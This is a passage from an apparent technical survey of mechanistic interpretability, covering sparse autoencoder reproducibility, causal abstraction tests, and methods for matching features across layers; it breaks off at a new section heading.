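| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with 160 dictionary entries finds almost all of the 80 features, but different runs fill the spare entries differently. So dictionaries can disagree considerably even when a correct answer exists and each has nearly found it. Agreement between runs doesn't prove they are correct either, because they can share a bias. For instance, the pressure that creates the hole at "Lily" is the same in every run.

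Some critics object that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour, so there may be no single set of features to converge on. Song and colleagues answer that even a merely useful division is worth more if its parts are stable, and someone who thinks several divisions are valid could agree.

### Do atomic features exist?

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned the search for true parts into a theory that could fail. They assume that a network's vector for a text x is a sum

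f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

in which at most K of the M strengths z are above zero for any text, and that the strengths can be worked out from the vector. They then prove that this dictionary is the only efficient one, provided that every combination of K features occurs in enough different strengths. No dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly can make do with fewer than K active features per text. If it has fewer than M directions, some texts will need at least 2K.

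Dividing a network into parts is like choosing words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until they want to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the situations vary.

The proof doesn't show that real networks satisfy the assumption. Peng and colleagues also prove that if a network does satisfy it, a dictionary that is too small will still find the most common atomic features, and larger dictionaries will find more. They tested three predictions that follow from this on two embedding models, which are networks that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts.

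They first predicted that many features in a small dictionary would reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the features in one model and 69% in the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. When they compared features by the texts on which they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on the pair of training sets. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of directions matched, and the median was 1%. The overlap between SAEs therefore probably doesn't come just from similar training data.

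The boldest prediction was that general features lost to splitting would reappear in larger dictionaries. The table tracks the feature for words that start with "a" in one of the two models, showing the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated it.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
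| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 features, the dictionary mostly represented these words with mixtures, such as a direction for "ab" plus some of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. A large enough dictionary separated them into a feature for "a" and a feature for each specific beginning.

Their larger dictionaries could also use up to 128 features at once, instead of 32. When they gave the small dictionaries the same limit, the dip in the middle disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mostly from allowing too few active features. This could also explain some of what Leask and colleagues saw, because their dictionaries used only about 35 to 44 features per token at every size. "Einstein" may be a molecule that would have broken up if their dictionaries had used more features per token.

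These are the best results so far for the view that networks have natural divisions. But they come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. About 30% of the small dictionaries' features didn't persist. The network also may not use a feature even if it appears in every dictionary.

The theory also assumes that each feature is a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features with several dimensions, such as a circle of activations. An SAE can cover a circle with a few directions or with dozens, and each extra one reduces the loss a little. If a common feature has this shape, an SAE may use most of its dictionary on it. In one simulation, 100 million units represented only 3 million features. A feature like this has no natural number of parts,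 at least for an SAE. The paper leaves open whether real SAEs behave this way. SAEs were not seen to cover artificial features with many directions when those features also varied in strength, which may be the more realistic case.

### When a few huge values distort the count

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to a model are, surprisingly, less reproducible than features overall. They trained SAEs from several seeds on ten language models and ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In the five most affected models, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features.

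They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that early MLPs write at a few positions in the residual stream. Because of them, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations. An SAE has to rebuild that direction, and it can do so in many ways. Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0):

- One SAE might use the single feature (1, 0, 0) with strength 10.
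- Another might use (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with strength 8.33, so that the second coordinates cancel.
- A third might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), also with strength 8.33.

All three SAEs are exact, but the cosine between any feature in the second and any in the third is only 0.36, so none of these features count as shared. When two features cancel each other, removing one also does great damage because nothing then cancels the other. Such features therefore rank highest in importance, although they make up only about 1% of the dictionary.

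The strengths sum to 10 for the single feature and 16.7 for either pair, so a penalty on strength should favour the single feature. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and sharing among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%. They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output, which raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

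The choice of ablation also matters. When a GPT-2 feature's strength was replaced with another value it takes when active, instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 were shared even without the correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change left sharing at only 27.5%, so zeroing doesn't fully explain the low sharing.

The corrected features are also better by the pluralists' standard. Delisle and Tan tried to make a model switch between "is" and "are", without reacting to irrelevant nouns, by changing five features chosen from the top 50. Using the corrected features raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B, but it reached only 7% on GPT-2. So some disagreement between dictionaries is an error to correct, whatever a researcher wants the features for.

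Even after the correction, sharing among all features in the dictionary stayed at only 44% to 68%. The correction also doesn't apply everywhere, since the two Gemma models tested already shared about 90% of their top features. But before treating a feature as part of a mechanism, a researcher can at least check that it recurs in a second run and isn't part of a cancelling pair.

Current methods are further from dividing a network completely than from dividing it consistently. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left 12–33% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then did only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that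 a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to reach.

### Dividing the weights instead

Sharkey and colleagues object that even a sparse autoencoder with a perfect dictionary divides only activations, which are a mechanism's inputs and outputs. The weights turn those inputs into outputs, so someone looking for the parts of a mechanism should perhaps divide the weights.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They look for pieces that add up to the network's weights, that are as simple as possible, and of which only a few are needed on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a version that is easier to train in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

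W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u. For every input, the method estimates which pieces matter, shrinks the others by random amounts, and checks that the network's output stays the same. Training favors estimates in which few pieces matter. Both papers tested the method on small artificial networks, mostly ones whose correct division the researchers already knew.

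Requiring the pieces to add up to the original matrix rules out few divisions, so the choice between them depends mostly on the requirement that few pieces be needed for each input. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be divided into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It can also be divided into a piece that copies their average to both places and a piece that adds back each number's difference from the average. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first division needs one piece at a time and the second needs two. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true.

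The correct division therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights, even in this tiny case. Someone who believes that networks have natural divisions can accept this by saying that the parts belong to a network together with the range of texts it processes. But a single head may contain many of these simple pieces, so they would still have to decide which ones to group together as one component.

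## Can a high-level algorithm settle which parts correspond?

Researchers can also compare parts of different networks by grouping components according to the variable they carry in a high-level algorithm. Two components correspond if they carry the same variable of the same algorithm, whatever their layer or size. A single neuron in one network could then correspond to a direction spread over hundreds of neurons in another.

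A part of a network can carry information about a variable without the network using that information, so we need a test for whether the part realises the variable. Under the usual test, given in *PLOT* (2026), a part realises a variable only if intervening on the part has the same effect as intervening on the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this test to Woodward's view of causation. On this account, an algorithm explains a network's output by identifying which changes inside the network would change the output.

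### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It might be running either of two algorithms:

- compute s = a + b, then output s + c;
- compute t = b + c, then output a + t.

Both always give the same answer, so we can't tell them apart from their inputs and outputs, but we can with an interchange intervention. This is activation patching from one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), except that we use the algorithm to predict exactly what the new output should be.

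Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 0, 7), whose sums are 6 and 11. The source's value of a + b is 4, so swapping it into the base run should give 4 + 3 = 7. The source's value of b + c is 7, so swapping that in should give 1 + 7 = 8. This pair of inputs in fact separates every possibility:

| What the swapped part carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 |
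| a | 9 |
| b | 4 |
| c | 10 |
| a + b | 7 |
| b + c | 8 |
| a + c | 13 |
| a + b + c | 11 |

Other pairs of inputs don't distinguish the two algorithms, because both predict the same output whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. This happens 6.7% of the time if the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With random digits, a part that carries b + c would score 6.7% on the test for a + b.

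Suppose one network stores a + b in three neurons of layer 2, and another stores it in a single neuron of layer 5. Swapping either part gives 7 on the pair above and matches the first algorithm on every other pair, so the two parts correspond under this criterion. They can be in different layers because the algorithm only requires that s comes after a and b and before the output, and they can differ in size because the test only measures effects. If layer 5 of the first network already holds the full sum, swapping that sum gives 11, so it doesn't correspond to the neuron in layer 5 of the second network.

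In a transformer, what layer 2 writes to the residual stream usually stays there for a few layers. Swapping the same direction after layer 3 or layer 4 might therefore also give 7, so the criterion doesn't determine which of these places is the part that carries a + b.

A part that holds a and b separately, without adding them, also passes the test, because swapping both numbers gives 7, just as swapping their sum would. The test shows that the part determines a + b and that the rest of the network uses nothing else from it, but it doesn't show that the network has already added the two numbers. A researcher can check this by swapping smaller pieces of the part. If swapping one of them gives 9, then a is still there separately.

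### The exact definition

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each, called its mechanism, that gives its value from the values of other variables. An intervention fixes a variable at some value regardless of its rule. Neural networks fit this description, with activations as the variables and rules that depend on the weights. *Causal Abstraction* calls the network the low-level model, L, and the algorithm the high-level model, H. An alignment between them consists of:

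- a division of L's variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable of H, plus a leftover group that H ignores;
- a map for each of H's variables that translates the activations of its group into a value of that variable.

Together these maps translate any state of the network into a state of the algorithm (call this translation τ) and an intervention on whole groups into an intervention on the algorithm (call this ω). H is a constructive abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

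τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

So intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Mathematicians say the two routes commute. In the addition example, i puts the source's activations into the group for s, and ω(i) sets s to 4. Both routes give an output of 7.

The alignment makes this useful for comparing parts because the grouping shows where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself reveal those locations.

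*Causal Abstraction* also proves that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Its main worked example uses all three. The task is to answer "true" for two pairs of shapes if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer check one pair and four check the other.

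In the base input "pentagon, pentagon; triangle, square", the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input "square, pentagon; triangle, triangle", the second pair matches. Replacing the base values of the four neurons that check the second pair with their source values changes the network's answer to "true", as the algorithm predicts. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of base and source, or 531,441 if each group of neurons gets its own source. The network's answer matches the algorithm's for all of these combinations.

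### Variables that don't line up with neurons

Networks that learn a task by themselves are rarely this tidy. A variable may lie along a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. Suppose two neurons together store s along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), and the network adds the two. The addition example then looks like this:

| What the researcher swaps | Activations | s | c | Output |
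|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| the first neuron | (−3.2, 4.2) | 1.44 | 5.08 | 6.52 |
| the second neuron | (−0.6, 7.4) | 5.56 | 4.92 | 10.48 |
| the direction for s | (0, 5) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The direction realises s, although neither neuron does. Researchers find such directions with distributed alignment search. In the intervention that *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes, they rotate the base and source activations into new coordinates, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back, and let the network continue. The search adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this framework to argue that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. The search covers one place in the network at a time,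 so locating a variable is slow. *PLOT* speeds this up by matching the effects of all the algorithm's variables with those of many candidate places at once.

A perfect match is rare in practice, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is. A researcher chooses how to measure the distance between the two results, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarise the distances, for instance by their average or maximum. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such measure. These choices can change how faithful an explanation appears. An algorithm that matches on 95% of swaps looks good on average, but it may fail on every input of one rare type, and those may be the inputs that matter for some safety purposes.

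*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) restates the theory of causal abstraction in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. This version covers cases where a researcher cannot set concepts independently of one another, such as three concepts stored along three directions in a plane. The paper also shows that if a detailed algorithm abstracts a network and a simpler one abstracts the detailed algorithm, then the simpler one abstracts the network. Parts that correspond under a detailed algorithm therefore still correspond under a simpler one that keeps the variable they represent, but the reverse need not hold.

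*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies several competing definitions and adds a stricter one. The stricter definition requires each mechanism of the algorithm to match its own arrangement of low-level mechanisms, whereas the usual definition only compares the results of interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real examples meet this standard.

All of this assumes that somebody can propose an algorithm, which is easy for addition but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements instead. They prove that the high-level variables are unique, up to trivial relabelling, if each has "anchors", which are low-level variables that influence it and no other high-level variable, and low-level variables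 that it alone influences. Polysemantic neurons make poor anchors, so it isn't clear how often language models would meet this condition.

### Many explanations of one small network

A test for correspondence is much less useful if too many algorithms and parts pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

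They first deleted parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neuron's inputs. They found 45,543 labelings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

One neuron can get two labels. For example, a neuron that outputs A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 counts.

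They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network passed the interchange test for both algorithms. Across the two, 159 different ways of matching the variables to neurons each had an accuracy of 100%.

Both results make it harder to use a high-level algorithm to settle which parts correspond. If two networks each realise "A or B" in ten places, the criterion yields a hundred corresponding pairs. If both algorithms fit, a neuron may correspond to one part of another network under the first algorithm and to a different part under the second. Explanatory pluralism doesn't remove this conflict, because Méloux and colleagues held the aim and the method fixed.

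As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way to match an algorithm to neurons. But networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, probably because they had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks but also does much more, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears in large models should show why.

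Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to accept the ambiguity, as long as an explanation allows good predictions and control. Another is to prefer the smallest circuit, but they doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They find stricter tests more promising. An explanation would have to account for all the network's states and justify leaving components out. This would probably help with the circuits, because half of a redundant pair can pass for the whole mechanism when everything outside it is deleted, so some of the 85 circuits may be incomplete parts of one larger one. They also point to Vilas and colleagues' framework, which requires an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

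### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, on five assumptions:

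1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns interventions whose values come from running the models on actual inputs, which are the ones that researchers use in practice.

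The addition example shows roughly why it holds. In a network that computes b + c, the early-layer activations still identify a, b and c, by the second assumption. A flexible map can therefore calculate a + b from them, even though the network never does. When the researcher swaps in the source's value of a + b, the map has to turn the result back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 7, so the map can produce those. The network passes the test for an algorithm it doesn't run because the map does the addition.

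Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with a reversible neural network as the map. On the task of comparing two pairs, accuracy with rotations had dropped in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With the more flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It still exceeded 80% in an untrained network with random weights.

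They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on the name task that earlier researchers had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA (as in "Mary, John, John, Mary"), and uses it to pick the name. The flexible map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. For the largest model, which starts to perform the task at about step 3,000 of training, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint they tried, including the one from before training.

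These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They also fell short of it in one case, where the algorithm's inner variable was a complete copy of one of the inputs and accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too small for this case. A perfect map may exist even if training can't find it.

### Restricting the maps

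The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear ones when a researcher has reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables as directions. In their largest language model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope if the map captures something the model has learned. But they admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have been learning part of the task.

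Restricting the maps can also make researchers miss correspondences. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map won't capture it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that two networks have no part in common. *Causal Abstraction* allows non-linear maps for this reason, citing small recurrent networks with "onion" representations that a rotation can't separate into variables.

*Parasite Features* (November 2026) shows that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that the combination imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. On harder tasks, rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations. A more flexible kind of linear map did better but was also more likely to find false pathways, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

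Testing the map on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently fitted particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. A researcher can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is as high there, it comes from the map and is not evidence of what the trained network computes.

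With these checks, an algorithm can settle whether two parts correspond, but only relative to that algorithm and to one kind of map. For example, researchers can test whether two directions both carry a + b, under a rotation, on inputs the search never saw. Even if they do, the two directions may also realise other variables, and other parts may realise a + b.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

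*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a method for determining whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how they work. If the method works, a researcher could study a small model and apply the resulting explanation to a large one.

Sun and Toneva call a high-level algorithm that explains a network an interpretation, and every network it explains an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This avoids part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because it compares sets of networks rather than one circuit with one algorithm. To allow for approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva also measure the distance between the two sets. For each implementation in either set, they find the distance to the nearest implementation in the other set. The largest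 of these distances is the distance between the interpretations.

Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples. Given networks A and B, it repeats the following steps:

1. Make a variant of A by changing components outside the circuit for the task. The variant should still work in the same way.
2. Check whether A's activations are at least as similar to the variant's as to B's. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, in both directions.
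3. Do the same with a variant of B.

If A and B share an interpretation, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If they don't, it should be closer nearly every time. The score is

1 − |(number of times a network was closer to its own variant) / n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons. With 10 rounds, a count of 10 out of 20 gives a score of 1, a count of 14 gives 0.6, and a count of 20 gives 0.

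Sun and Toneva tested this on a task where they knew the answer. The network receives ten numbers and outputs whether they are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, turned each into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same procedure got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting procedure, so the score seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

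They then compared language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights on the name task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for this task, while the Pythia models share a different one. The congruity scores fit this grouping, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But models in the same family also have similar training data, which could make their activations alike even if their algorithms weren't. Two Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

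The last experiment compared naming a word's part of speech with predicting the next token in GPT-2. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which seem to depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

Their theory explains when similar activations are good evidence of a shared interpretation. Let D be the distance between two interpretations and r the distance between the two networks' activations. Sun and Toneva prove that

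(r − e₁) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ collect errors, such as how badly a linear map approximates the activations and how much the networks' outputs differ. L measures how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes a little. Each κ, called compression, is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. A vague interpretation, such as "it solves the task somehow", has a large κ because every successful network implements it. The upper limit on D is then high even if r is zero, so similar activations show very little.

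The bounds also rest on assumptions about real networks, including that a linear map can approximately recover the output from every layer's activations. The choice of maps matters here too. Sun and Toneva note that if any map may connect a network to an interpretation, Sutter and colleagues' result implies that compression is as large as possible.

Measuring congruity requires knowing the circuit well enough to change only what lies outside it, though the researcher doesn't have to name the algorithm. Congruity gives one score for two whole networks. A high score suggests that the networks share an algorithm, but it doesn't show which of their parts correspond.

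## How are features in different layers matched?

Researchers match features across layers by comparing the features themselves, mostly within a single transformer, where every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 3 adds a direction d with strength 2, and no later layer writes along d, the stream after layer 10 still contains 2d. Separate SAEs for layers 3 and 10 can then both learn d as a decoder vector.

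Other parts of a transformer don't share a space in this way. For example, neuron 12 in the MLP of layer 3 and neuron 12 in the MLP of layer 4 have only their number in common.

Even two features in the same space can match in different senses. They may point in the same direction, represent the same thing, or have the same causal role. Each matching method tests only some of these kinds of match.

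### Comparing whole layers

The oldest methods compare whole layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who proposed describing a network by the distances between its responses to different inputs. A popular current measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019.

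Let X be a table of activations in one layer, with a row for each text and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for another layer. Shift every column so that its average is zero. In the linear form that *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) uses,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The general form, which *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024) sets out, lets the researcher choose how to measure the similarity between two texts. That choice is the "kernel" in the name.

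Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values on four texts are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). We can compare it with two other layers:

| The other layer contains | CKA |
|---|---|
| the same values, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 |
| a copy of the first neuron and nothing else | 0.71 |

After the rotation, each neuron is an equal mixture of the original two, but the score is still perfect because the measure is designed to ignore rotation. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) points out that reordering neurons or rotating the activations doesn't change the score. This makes the measure useful for comparing layers whose neurons have no natural order, but it also discards the information we would need to match one component with another. In the second comparison, the layer has lost half of what it represented, and the score doesn't show which half.

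### Comparing decoder vectors

Comparing decoder vectors takes less compute than any other way of matching individual features. It requires only the SAEs' weights, so a researcher can do it without running the network on any text. The match for a feature in layer A is the feature in layer B whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with its own. If the decoder vectors have length one, the cosine similarity is their dot product.

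If each feature in layer A is matched separately, several may get the same partner in layer B. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) prevents this with SAE Match, an early method that looks for the permutation, or reordering, of layer B's dictionary that minimizes the total squared difference between paired vectors. Standard algorithms can find the best permutation. For vectors of length one, minimizing this difference is the same as maximizing the sum of the pairs' cosines.

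The two rules can disagree even with two features in each layer. Suppose these are the cosines:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both A₁ and A₂ are most similar to B₁. But one-to-one matching pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because their total similarity (0.80 + 0.85) is higher than that of pairing A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂ (0.90 + 0.10). So whether A₁ is matched to B₁ depends on the other features in the dictionary. One-to-one matching also pairs every feature with one in the other layer, even if it resembles none of them. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one-to-one.

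Matching must also account for scale, because activations in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, and so do the thresholds that SAE features must exceed to become active. SAE Match multiplies each feature's decoder vector by its threshold and divides its encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged, but makes the matching favour pairs with similar thresholds as well as similar directions.

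The matches in Gemma 2 were checked by asking a language model whether the written descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Before layer 10, the answer was almost never yes. In later layers the matches were much better, and the similarity lasted for about five layers. The poor early results may be partly due to the SAEs, since the number of features active per token varied widely between the early layers' SAEs. Another test skipped a layer and rebuilt its output from the previous layer's matched features. From layer 10 on, this did little damage. But using the previous layer's own reconstruction, without any matching, worked about as well, so the test is only weak evidence that the pairs are right.

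A failed match is also hard to interpret. Even two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, so a feature may have no match in the next layer simply because that layer's SAE didn't learn it.

Researchers can match features in distant layers by matching each pair of neighbouring layers and chaining the results. Suppose a feature's direction turns by about 26 degrees in every layer, so vectors in neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.9. If each turn is unrelated to the earlier ones, the cosine between the first and last vectors is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 after five layers and 0.35 after ten. With a threshold of 0.7, each neighbouring pair would count as a match, but the first and last vectors would not. Pointing in nearly the same direction isn't transitive, and neither is being at the same level. A chain of matches can therefore show that a feature changed gradually without showing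 that the last feature is the same as the first.

### Where a feature came from

A feature in the stream after a layer may have been in the stream already, or the layer's attention or MLP may have added it. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compare its decoder vector with the dictionaries for all three sources and record the highest cosine in each. They had to train their own SAEs for the attention output, because the published ones covered vectors of 2,048 numbers and the stream has 2,304. They read the scores as follows:

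| Match in the stream before the layer | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the layer passed the feature on |
| high | high | the layer processed the feature |
| low | high | the layer created the feature |
| low | low | cosine doesn't explain it |

Repeating the matching backwards through the layers produces a flow graph, which traces one feature back to related features in earlier layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the early layers were hard to interpret, and fewer new features seemed to appear after layer 18.

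The graphs suggest that earlier features cause later ones, so Laptev and colleagues tested this by removing a feature's predecessor from the activations and checking whether the feature turned off. It turned off much more often when they removed the predecessor with the highest cosine similarity than when they removed one chosen at random from the five highest. This is good evidence that cosine similarity contains some causal information. When a feature had several active predecessors, removing one had less effect, as we would expect if they can partly substitute for each other.

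They also used the graphs to steer the model. Suppressing related features in several layers kept the model away from a scientific topic better than suppressing only the starting features. The graphs are therefore useful in practice, but some of their links could still be wrong, because suppressing a group of physics features can help whether or not the features descend from one another.

### Do similar directions have similar meanings?

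In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared the directions of matched features with their machine-written explanations. They measured how far each pair's similarity exceeded that of random vectors, in standard deviations. Then they compared the explanations of the most persistent pairs (above 50) with those of the least persistent (below 5):

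| Model | Similarity of explanations, most persistent pairs | Least persistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.682 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Features that keep their direction also tend to keep their meaning. But in GPT-2, the great majority of the persistent pairs were single-token features for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". A single-token feature is active on one word and its variants, so it is unusually easy to describe, and two explanations that both mention "Cruz" will be similar. The result is convincing for names, but it doesn't show that a persistent direction for something like irony or legal reasoning would also keep its meaning. A better test would compare persistent and non-persistent pairs among features of the same kind.

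Directions also persist better between some layers than others. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the features in layer 0 had no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine similarity above 0.3. Between layers 1 and 2, the figure was only 16.0%.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder vectors are the wrong thing to compare. SAEs in different layers learn to reconstruct different distributions of activations, so their vectors are comparable only when the layers are close together. They instead describe a feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is. To put two features in a common space, they represent all of these tokens by their activations in one of the two layers. The distance between the features is then the cheapest way of turning one set of weighted tokens into the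 other:

distance = smallest possible total of (weight moved × distance moved)

Suppose one feature is active equally on "Paris" and "London", and another equally on "London" and "Rome". Half of the first feature's weight is on "Paris", and only that half has to move to "Rome" to match the second feature. If "Paris" and "Rome" are 0.4 apart, the distance between the features is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Counting only shared tokens would show that the features agree on half their tokens, but would not account for how similar "Paris" and "Rome" are.

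Cao and colleagues report that their method matches features more accurately than decoder vectors did, between both neighbouring and distant layers. It comes closer to testing what a feature represents, but it can't show whether the network uses two matched features in the same way, because it is based only on when they are active.

### Causes that point in other directions

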